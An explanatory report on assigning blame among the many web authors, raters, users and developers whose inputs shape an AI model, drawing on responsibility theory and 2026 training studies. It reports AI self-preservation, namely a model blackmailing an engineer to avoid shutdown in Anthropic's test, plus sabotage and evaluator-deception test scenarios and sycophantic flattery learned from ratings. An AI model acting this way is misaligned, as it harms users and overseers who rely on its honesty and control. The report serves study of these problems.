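# Apportioning Blame Among Thousands of Small Contributors to an AI Model's Behavior

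## Who contributes to a model's behavior, and what does it mean to hold them responsible?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior comes from numerical settings, often hundreds of billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts to fit examples, rather than from a list of rules written by programmers. People supply most of those examples, directly or indirectly. Some wrote the web pages, books and computer code in the training data. Companies paid others to write or judge answers, and still others clicked a rating button while using an earlier version of the model.

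Sometimes a model's behavior is harmful. It may flatter a user into a bad decision, repeat a slander or, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did in a safety test in 2025, resort to blackmail. If thousands or millions of people each contributed a small part of what caused the harm, it is unclear who deserves blame and who should pay. In this report, a *small contributor* is a person whose text, label, rating or feedback is one of thousands or more inputs to a model's training. The *developer* is the organization that selects the data, trains the model and releases it.

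### From web page to finished model

Training begins with *pretraining*, its largest stage. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of which automated programs copy from the public web, and cuts it into tokens, units about the size of a short word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's settings to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. Every page changes the same settings, and later pages change them again, so no page's influence is stored separately. The people who wrote the text include forum posters, journalists, novelists, programmers, encyclopedia editors and spammers. Most of them wrote for human readers, and many wrote before language models existed.

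A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce five more, because web pages often list questions. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behavior. Annotators, usually contractors, write sample requests and good answers, following the developer's instructions. Because the set is so much smaller, one annotator's example generally affects the model far more than one web page does.

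Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. So the developer has the model produce two answers to the same request and asks a rater which is better. The records of these choices are *preference data*. The developer uses them to train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, r. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

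P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The main model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning moves the main model toward answers that score well. A rater's click therefore affects the main model indirectly, by helping to shape a scoring rule that is applied to many answers the rater never saw.

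Users contribute after release by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down and through their conversations, which the developer may use in later training, depending on its terms and each user's settings. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that data from live applications commonly flows back to the providers of AI services, which draws customers and end-users into production.

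Some training methods need fewer human raters. Developers have existing models write training examples or grade answers against a written list of principles, and they train on mathematical and programming tasks where software can check the answer. But the models that write and grade also learned from people, so many small contributors still influence the new model, though less directly.

The developer's staff work on every stage. They choose which sites to copy and discard pages that look like spam, duplicates or abuse. They also weight what is left. If they run the encyclopedia articles through training three times and the forum posts once, each encyclopedia sentence has three chances to change the model's settings. They write the raters' instructions, decide how strongly the reward model should influence training, test the resulting model and release it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*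 (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation on machine learning and law, lists the creation of expressive works and the creation of data as separate stages in the supply chain of generative AI. The separation matters for blame because someone other than the poet turns a poem into training data.

### What "responsible" can mean

A rater who chose a flattering answer is clearly responsible for a model's flattery in one sense, but perhaps not at all in another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these senses, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

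A person is *causally responsible* for an outcome if they helped bring it about, even if they were not the only or most important cause. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose a model picks up a bad habit if at least 1,000 pages in its training data display it, and 5,000 pages do. Deleting any one page would change nothing. But any one page together with 999 of the others is enough to produce the habit, and those 999 alone are not. All 5,000 authors therefore count as causes. The test is easy to meet, which is harmless as long as nobody treats meeting it as a finding of guilt.

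*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame. It requires not only causation but also control, foresight and a failure to meet a duty or standard of care. *Legal responsibility* means owing compensation or a penalty. Negligence is the main legal basis for compensating accidental harm in English-speaking legal systems. To establish it, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

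The law can also hold people liable who did nothing blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, which fits negligence better than the employer's case. Legal liability and moral blame can therefore exist without each other. A developer might owe money for a harm that nobody on its staff deserves blame for, while a troll who filled a forum with lies might deserve blame for what a model learned there but owe nothing.

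Blame and liability concern what has already happened. *Role-responsibility*, the remaining sense in Porter and colleagues' scheme, is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. An engineer in charge of filtering the data has such duties before anything goes wrong. Someone who wrote a blog post ten years ago holds no position in the making of the model, so they have no such duties.

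### Many hands, from government offices to machine learning

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people produced together. Thompson was writing about the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson proposed judging officials personally instead, by asking whether each one helped to cause the result and acted voluntarily, and by examining the excuses they offer on each count.

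Thompson (2014) returned to the problem decades later in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and argued that this personal approach applies to more cases than people assume. Whether individuals can be held responsible depends largely on how the outcome is described. No individual may have caused the environmental damage of a vast oil spill, but it may be possible to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Ignorance is not always an excuse either, because an executive need only have foreseen that crews sometimes neglect procedures, not which crew would do so. Both points apply to AI. No one is obviously responsible for the outcome if it is described as "the model manipulates people", but several people are if it is described as "the company released the model after its own tests had shown manipulation".

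Thompson concedes, though, that after everyone has received as much blame as they deserve, the disaster may still be larger than the sum of what the individuals did. Blaming only the organization does not solve this problem, because its members still suffer the consequences and are then treated as all equally guilty or all excused. Thompson proposes focusing on the future instead. Investigators should establish who did what, mainly to find defects in the organization's structure. Specific people should then oversee that structure, so that it is clear whom to blame if it fails again.

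The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. She counted it among four barriers to accountability, along with the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the blaming of the computer itself, and the software industry's practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate the four levels at which she found many hands in software:

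- Companies and other institutions produce software, and inside them no single person answers for all the development decisions.
- Different groups of engineers write different modules, and often rely on code from outsiders.
- The finished system depends on other software systems, which may be unreliable or may fit together badly.
- Hardware plays a part as well, so a failure may lie in the code, in the machine or in the connection between the two.

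Machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign. Cooper and colleagues point out that a bias may enter with the choice of a dataset and grow when engineers later pick the "best" of several trained models by a measure they chose themselves. Many teams also start from another company's pretrained model, which already has many contributors of its own. Cobbe and colleagues add that contributors now often work for separate firms. A company that builds an application on another firm's model sends requests to a service it does not control, and may know little about the rest of the supply chain behind it.

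Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. That is plausible for a chain of companies and components, but much less obviously true for one web page among billions. In their account of who acts in the process, they mention designers, engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists. They describe data as something these people collect, and hardly mention the people who wrote it. They bring up users in a footnote, where they warn that once end-users have taken part in a system's design, others can shift the blame for a failure onto the users it harmed.

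Blame can fall on the wrong person as well as disappear. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the driver was negligent, but investigators had also documented serious engineering failures. The driver was a convenient target as the last person in the chain. A language model's developer could instead blame the first people in the chain, those who wrote the training text, by saying that the model only picked up what people write on the internet.

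### The responsibility gap is a different problem

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a problem similar to that of many hands but with a different cause. Responsibility requires control, and a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may be outside anyone's control. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator's program had changed in use. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

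Either problem can occur without the other. If a single engineer had built the elevator, there would be no problem of many hands, but Matthias's gap would remain. A government ministry with no computers still has the problem of many hands, but it has no learning machine and so no gap of his kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the related point against Matthias that bureaucracies and corporations left people with nobody to blame long before machines could learn. Other writers don't separate the two. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, offers many hands as another way of conceiving the responsibility gap.

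It is better to keep responsibility gaps separate from the problem of many hands, because they call for different evidence. Showing a gap means showing that no one could have predicted or prevented the behavior. The problem of many hands requires only that a great many people contributed, even if some of them had plenty of control. Matthias's example of a gap is an elevator that keeps learning while in use, and language models resemble it only in part. Most of their learning takes place before release, when the developer can still change the data, run tests or decide not to release. The developer's control is incomplete, because tests never cover every situation and, as Matthias also stressed, nobody can simply read off what a neural network has stored. But it far exceeds the control of anyone who supplied a page or a click.

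### Strangers without a plan

Thompson's officials and Nissenbaum's engineers worked inside organizations. They had job descriptions, superiors they could object to, and at least a rough idea of what they were producing together. Small contributors have much less of this, and some have none.

| Contributor | Knows that the input is for training? | Relation to the developer | Sees the effect on the model? |
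|---|---|---|---|
| Author of web text | Usually not, above all for older text | None | No |
| Annotator or rater | Yes | Paid, often through a contracting firm, and working under instructions | Rarely |
| User who gives feedback | Sometimes, from the terms of service | Customer | Hardly ever |
| Developer's staff | Yes | Employees | Yes, through testing |

Writing about automated driving, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a car whose software draws on the driving experience of many other motorists. Much like small contributors to an AI model, those motorists affect how the car behaves, though they have never met its driver and have no say in its design.

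The world's web authors probably do not form a group that could bear responsibility. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, a random collection of individuals has no cooperation or other relationship that creates a further entity to blame, so any responsibility belongs to the members individually. This matters for the stricter definition of many hands that Ibo van de Poel and colleagues proposed in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reserve the term for cases where one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible but none of the individuals in it. A developer is such a collective, but web authors are not, so under this definition they do not have a problem of many hands among themselves. Their case instead raises a very large number of separate, mostly very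 small questions about individual responsibility.

Van de Poel and colleagues allow for "occasional collections", people who lack a common aim but could reasonably be expected to organize to prevent a harm. Their case study is a manure processing facility in the Netherlands, where farmers had agricultural organizations and a ministry to deal with. Raters on the same project might meet this description, since they could compare notes and complain together about bad instructions. It is hard to see how the people who wrote a billion web pages could organize in this way.

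*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests that if a model's bias is already present in the English language, then responsibility seems to lie with the entire community of English speakers, past and present. This may well be right about what caused the bias, but it has little use for assigning blame, because many of those speakers are dead and cannot answer for anything, and those still alive cannot tell from it what they should have done differently.

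The contributions also can no longer be told apart once training is over. A ministry keeps minutes, and a software team normally keeps a log of who changed which line of code, so an investigator can at least start from a record of individual acts. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the many hands in a trained model as "folded into a single artifact". Someone who discovers a harmful behavior and examines the model's settings will not find a name attached to any of them.

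## Can ordinary web texts make a model behave badly?

Researchers can find out how a kind of text affects a model by changing the training data, training again and comparing the behavior. In 2026 several groups did this with writing about AI, which ranges from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. If a model trained on such text is told that it is an AI, it may behave like the AIs described there. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. If this happens, some of the people who wrote to warn about dangerous AI have contributed slightly to the problem.

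### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model handled a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was about to shut the model down, and that Kyle, the engineer who would do it, was having an affair. Models that threatened Kyle typically reasoned that they could not pursue their goal once switched off, and that the affair gave them leverage. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers. Other companies' models also used blackmail.

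Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account that Anthropic published in May. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behavior. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

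Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the behavior largely to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of this training consisted of chats with a user that did not include tool use, in which a model acts by sending emails or running programs. To a model trained this way, an inbox full of secrets and an approaching shutdown look like the opening of a dramatic story. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude continued the story by acting as it predicted an AI character would, a prediction it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

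Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. If that training accidentally rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen. The result is weaker evidence against the side-effect explanation, because the scaled-down run concentrated on safety data and left out most of the training for other abilities. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit that studies how pretraining shapes models' values, suspects that rewarding models for completing long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, but Anthropic's run did not test that.

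In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct more firmly to a character called Claude than to AIs in general. But the comparison does not show where the other characters' conduct came from.

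Anthropic also tried to change the model's expectations directly. It had a model write fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, then trained a pretrained model further on 14 million tokens of these stories, which reduced misbehavior. A much larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. To address the gap in safety training, Anthropic added tool descriptions to some training exercises. Behavior in the tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

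These experiments establish that documents can change a model's conduct in situations the documents never describe, but not that gloomy web text caused the blackmail. The stories may have supplied something the model lacked without undoing any particular influence, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. To test the web text itself, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a Claude without it and run the scenario again. A different kind of text could also be responsible, since thrillers and news reports contain plenty of humans who blackmail someone when cornered. Anthropic was less guarded in a public post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, where it wrote that it believed "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil".

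Even if that belief is right, Anthropic could stop the behavior without changing the web text. Its most efficient remedy was training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations, about as much text as 25 novels, cut misbehavior across three such tests from 22 percent to around 1 percent. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. If the company's explanation is correct, the web text and the gap in safety training both caused the blackmail, but only the developer could find and close the gap.

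### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the kind of experiment that Anthropic's account lacks. They compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, or numerical settings. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from another 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, a stage called *midtraining*. The versions differed mainly in what they had read about AI:

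- The unfiltered model received the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that a list of AI-related terms flagged. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, and they filled the space with repeats of other documents.
- A third model received the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AIs that choose to misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of its tokens.
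- A fourth received the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that choose to behave well.

Existing language models wrote the artificial documents in the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an acceptable and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developer's specification or loyal to the AI's own values, while hiding that loyalty from evaluators. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the model learned carried over to new topics.

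The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on the first set and 40 percent on the held-out topics. Filtering lowered these rates to 31 and 22 percent. This drop is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text matters, because the researchers removed only text that people had put online for other reasons. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised the first rate to 51 percent but left the held-out rate at 40. Those about well-behaved AIs lowered the rates much more than filtering did, to 9 and 6 percent.

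A rough calculation suggests how little the average page contributed. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens from the pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of similar size whose documents averaged about a thousand tokens. If the same average holds here, about 46 million documents together accounted for the 14-point difference on the first set, or about three ten-millionths of a percentage point each. Nobody can check that figure for a particular page this way, because each version of the model cost about $35,000 to train.

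The 14 points also should not be attributed entirely to gloomy stories, because the filter removed much else. It discarded any document that mentioned OpenAI, HAL 9000 or large language models, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. The filter rejected a news report on a public hearing about military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers. The filtered model was therefore trained on very little text about AI of any kind, good or bad. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random, which the researchers attribute to a poor grasp of how an AI is supposed to behave.

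The baseline has a weakness too. Each question has two options, so a model that guessed would score 50 percent, close to the unfiltered model's 45 percent. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency of all the versions to choose an answer because of its position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so this tendency pulls a score toward 50 percent regardless of what the model has learned about AI. It may account for some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

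### When bad examples improve the finished model

Tice and colleagues then trained all their models on the same set of about two million example conversations, followed by some 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions that received the documents about misbehaving AIs only near the end, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens after it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices, with results for the held-out topics in brackets.

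| What the model read about AI | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45 (40) | 35 (29) |
| Filtered web text | 31 (22) | 31 (25) |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51 (40) | 27 (19) |
| Misbehaving AIs added in midtraining only | 67 (60) | 45 (38) |
| Misbehaving AIs added in the final billion tokens | 74 (68) | 46 (39) |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9 (6) | 13 (10) |

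The model that had read the extra documents about misbehaving AIs throughout its training started out worse than the unfiltered model and ended up better. It still behaved better under all four opening instructions the researchers tried, such as telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Drawing on earlier work by others, Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with many examples of bad conduct may represent it more distinctly, which gives later training a clearer target. The same model's misbehavior also dropped early in midtraining, while it was still reading about misbehaving AIs, and the researchers could not explain why.

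When the researchers used such documents only at the end of training, the models did worse than the unfiltered one, although they were trained on only about a tenth as many. The same kind of text lowered the final rate by 8 points or raised it by about 10, depending on when the developer used it.

A story about a treacherous AI may make the finished model worse or better, depending on decisions that strangers make years later about the order of the data and the training that follows. Pouring a barrel of waste into a river, by contrast, makes the water dirtier, and what the water company does downstream affects only how much harm results. To blame the story's author for the model's conduct, one would have to know at least that the story made the conduct worse. Writing about well-behaved AIs had a steadier effect in this experiment. It helped at every stage, though later training removed a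 little of the benefit.

The results for the finished models are also hard to reconcile. Removing the web's existing text about AI improved the model slightly, from 35 to 31 percent, but adding more text about misbehaving AIs improved it further. The filter may have removed much besides stories of misconduct, or the effect of such stories may change direction as their number grows. Either way, nobody can divide the effect of removing millions of documents by their number and assume that the next document would push the model the same way.

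The reversal is uncertain because the researchers could train each version only once. Their margins of error reflect different wordings of the questions, not how much the results would vary if someone trained the models again. An 8-point difference might shrink or disappear with retraining. The effect of the late additions, which raised the rate to around 70 percent before later training, is less likely to be due to chance.

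### Larger models and harder tests

The models in these experiments are far smaller than commercial models, and multiple-choice questions show which answer a model favors, but not how it would act if it had access to an inbox and knew a secret. Tice and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that their models lacked the skills for longer, more realistic tasks. They also left out reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to a correct solution.

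OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addresses part of this question. The company trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another copy on as many about misbehaving ones. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The kind of document made little difference on most of the conversation tests, and no copy was consistently better when the models worked on longer tasks as agents.

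OpenAI's tests included a version of the blackmail scenario. The copy trained on texts about well-behaved AIs did best, but the copy trained on texts about misbehaving AIs still did better than the one trained on neither. On another test, of difficult trade-offs that affect human well-being, the copy trained on the bad examples did best. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on any texts about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that later training corrects it more easily. Tice and colleagues made a similar guess. OpenAI's results mean that the evidence for the surprising benefit of bad examples no longer comes only from Tice and colleagues' small models.

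Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. Anthropic's documents explained principles and character, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI used short fictional scenarios and then rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. Early text may have a lasting effect mainly when later training reinforces the same behavior.

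Minder and colleagues found something similar when they trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of the desired assistant, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The finished models made better choices in moral dilemmas, but the gains shrank when the later training examples did not match that voice. They also trained a version that learned nothing from documents a classifier had rated as harmful, which made up 5.5 percent of the text. Its ranking of values, with learning and creativity at the top, resembled that of the unfiltered model, whereas removing AI-related text had changed the multiple-choice scores of Tice and colleagues' models.

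*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides independent evidence that pretraining has lasting effects on a model. Persona vectors are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a character type. They form during pretraining, and researchers can still use them to steer the model's behavior after all later training. Researchers don't yet know which texts produce them.

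However, texts can leave a lasting mark on a model without controlling what it does. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favored was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter favored a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed so that the dispatcher picked the cheapest crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. In ordinary conversation, both models described the charter and endorsed it about equally, so a developer who only talked to them would not have noticed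 the difference.

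## How do small biases among raters and users become a large fault?

Developers collect raters' and users' opinions of a model's answers and train the model on them. Most of these opinions are sensible, and any bias may be too slight to notice in one person's work. Whether the bias matters depends on how it affects training. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate.

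### From a slight preference to a strong habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a bias in ratings carries over into a model's behavior. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

Suppose a user says something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeing one 52.5 percent of the time. To predict that rate, the reward model must score agreeing answers higher by ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10.

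The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behavior. The optimization strength, β, sets the balance: the larger it is, the further the model may move in pursuit of a higher score. If training finds the best possible compromise, the probability of each answer becomes

p_β(y) = p_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here y is a possible answer to a given request and r(y) is its score. The model gives that answer with probability p_base(y) before this training and p_β(y) after it. Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus weights each answer by e^(β·r), which grows exponentially with the answer's score.

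The central theorem follows from this formula. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it does not. Then

E_β[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

E_base[g] and E_β[g] are the averages of g before and after training, which measure how often the model agrees. Cov_base is the covariance of g and the weight across the original model's answers. Training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones.

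In the example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0, every agreeing answer scores 0.10, and the original model agreed with false claims 30 percent of the time. At strength 10, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^1, or about 2.72, and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, about 1.52, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), about 0.36. Dividing the covariance by Z gives about 0.24, so the rate of agreement with false claims rises from 30 to 54 percent.

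| Optimization strength | Weight of an agreeing answer | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 76% |

The ratings are the same in every row. The fault requires both the raters' preference and the training strength the developer chose. If raters had no preference, all the weights would be equal and training at any strength would leave the rate at 30 percent.

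The developer's choice of strength also affects how much a single comparison matters. If raters made 100,000 comparisons and one went the other way, the final rate would change by about 0.0009 percentage points at strength 1 and about 0.015 percentage points at strength 20, or about 17 times as much.

The 52.5 percent figure also does not show which raters are biased. Every rater may lean slightly toward agreement, or one in twenty may always choose the agreeing answer while the others choose at random. A rater with a slight lean would have trouble noticing it, because over 400 pairs they would pick about 210 agreeing answers instead of 200, a surplus that chance often produces. Over 100,000 pairs the surplus is 2,500, far too large to be chance, but only the developer sees all the ratings.

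The strength can even determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose the original model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and raters compare each with the same correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 56 percent of the time, but they prefer the tenth, a grotesque piece of flattery, only 5 percent of the time. Its score is low enough to pull the average score for agreeing below the score for correcting. At a strength of 0.1, the model agrees slightly less than before, 29.9 percent of the time. At a strength of 10, it almost never gives the grotesque answer but gives the other nine more often, so it agrees 81 percent of the time.

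These calculations assume unlimited ratings and perfect training, so real models won't match the numbers. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

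A developer who knows about the tilt can also cancel it by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the first example, a penalty of 0.10 is enough. Such answers are hard to recognize reliably because users often imply a false claim without stating it.

### What raters actually prefer

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge how far each answer in three public collections of human comparisons validated what the user had said. In all three, raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Leaving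 out ties, raters in Community Alignment chose the more validating answer about 52.5 percent of the time, as in the example.

Much of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right and it is good to confirm a true claim. The preference is more worrying when the claim is false or indefensible, and in those cases the collections differ. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less validating one. The bias therefore depends on which raters the developer asks, about which conversations and with what instructions.

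Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could become sycophantic even if every rater judged every pair correctly, which would make it harder to blame the raters. If most users in a collection are right, raters may prefer agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn the cruder lesson that agreement earns reward.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained versions of a small model using scores from an AI judge instead of these human ratings. The judge scored answers for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model had written the judge's instructions without any mention of sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers compared versions trained to express each value with versions trained to express its opposite. After 10 training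 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. This growth fits the theory, although the effect is modest and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. Randomly chosen values shifted behavior in both directions.

### Inconsistent, tired and strained raters

Raters are not very consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, about what one would expect if each person had an 80 percent chance of choosing a particular answer each time. If such errors are random, they largely cancel out in a large collection, but a bias that many raters share remains.

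*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found signs that raters' inconsistency is not purely random. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In one dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted their consistency, so a developer could not easily have screened out the inconsistent ones in advance.

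Fatigue may matter too, but the evidence is thin. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later ones, and agreement among the three fell most steeply at about the same time. If tired raters of AI answers kept clicking on the left-hand one, the developer could prevent a bias by randomizing the order, but this would not help if tiredness made raters favor the more soothing answer.

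*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a possible effect of this second kind, in which raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In one illustration, these raters supply a fifth of all ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. That raises the overall preference for comforting answers from 50 to 53 percent and creates a reward gap of about 0.12, slightly larger than in the first example.

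Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and it would add less information than the developer might expect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, their ratings are as informative as those of about 48 independent people. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that any of this happens to people who compare AI answers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they offer their paper as a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

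### Sycophancy without a sycophantic example

A model can also become sycophantic when no human rater has compared the answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developer published the training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The model switched 12 percent of the time after fine-tuning on example answers and 32 percent after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

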